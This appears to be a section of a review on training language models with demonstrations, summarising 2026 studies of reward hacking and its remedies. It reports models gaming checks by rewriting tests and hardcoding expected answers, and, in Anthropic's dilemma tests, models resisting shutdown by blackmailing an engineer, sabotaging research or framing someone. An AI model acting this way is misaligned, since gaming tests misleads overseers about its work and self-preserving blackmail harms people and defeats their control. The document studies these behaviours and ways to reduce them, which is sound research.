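Demonstrations can make the problem worse. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task from number puzzles, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. When they trained eight small models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

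The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. All the solutions passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent passed by cheating. After both stages of training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96 per cent of its final answers. Cheating did not become common in some other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before imitation, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried.

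The cheating also spread to a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 per cent. On these problems the model copied expected answers into its code, so it had learned more than the single trick of rewriting tests. Khalifa and colleagues could find every bad example because the puzzle's true answer is easy to check, which would be much harder for most software.

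Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations throughout training instead of only at the start. A discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the model's answers, as in GAIL, and the reward is

(1 if the answer passes the test, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's estimated probability that it is a demonstration)

They tried this on the same puzzle with demonstrations from o4-mini, 10 per cent of which cheated. Suppose the model cheats 90 per cent of the time and the discriminator considers only whether an answer cheats. A cheating answer then gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and an honest correct one gets 0.9. The reward for cheating therefore falls as the model cheats more often. Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them worked much worse on this puzzle, because a cheating answer still earned the full point for passing.

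The model's true success rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and its cheating rate ended at 1 per cent. The simplified calculation predicts a cheating rate of about 10 per cent, at which cheating is equally common in both sets of answers. The discriminator may have detected the model's cheating from other details.

Imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating rates above 96 per cent, even with KL penalties, but these penalties were very weak. If the model trained by imitation cheats one time in ten, a model that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence of 2.3 from it. At the highest strength tested, 0.01, the penalty is only 0.023, while passing the test is worth 1. Stronger penalties do reduce cheating, but they can also prevent useful learning. In a coding test from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), cheating reached 49.8 per cent without a penalty. A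 stronger KL penalty suppressed it, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the original model's.

Damani and colleagues also tested their method with human demonstrations, though on style rather than cheating. With 22,000 bug fixes written by programmers, it raised the share of working fixes from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits about as small as the programmers' own. Ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well on the tests but tended to rewrite the whole program. They measured diversity directly in short stories, where more than half of those from ordinary training had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human ones. The discriminator kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to the human one.

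None of these experiments tests whether human demonstrations prevent cheating by an agent that works through many steps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a defence for such agents that relies only partly on examples. The model's developers added alignment data midway through training, removed leaked solutions from the environments, and audited the model's behaviour throughout.

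### Advice about ethical dilemmas

Examples can also correct behaviour without any reward function. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this for its Claude models. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average.

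The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Adding explanations of the AI's ethical reasoning helped far more than good behaviour alone. They then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
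| Same, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | 3% |
| Same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like the test improved results on that test but not on separate automated audits. Training on the advice examples generalised further, and the resulting model did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like those in the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

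The change in who faced the dilemma may not explain the whole difference. The advice examples had also been revised in a final step to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as who faced the dilemma.

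Claude wrote the examples, including the users' messages, the answers and the revisions. People contributed the constitution and the instructions for generating them. Most of the experiments used a form of imitation, which corrected behaviour but did not repair a reward function, so a later round of reinforcement learning could still reward cheating.

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which together cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can develop once it has learned to hack its reward.
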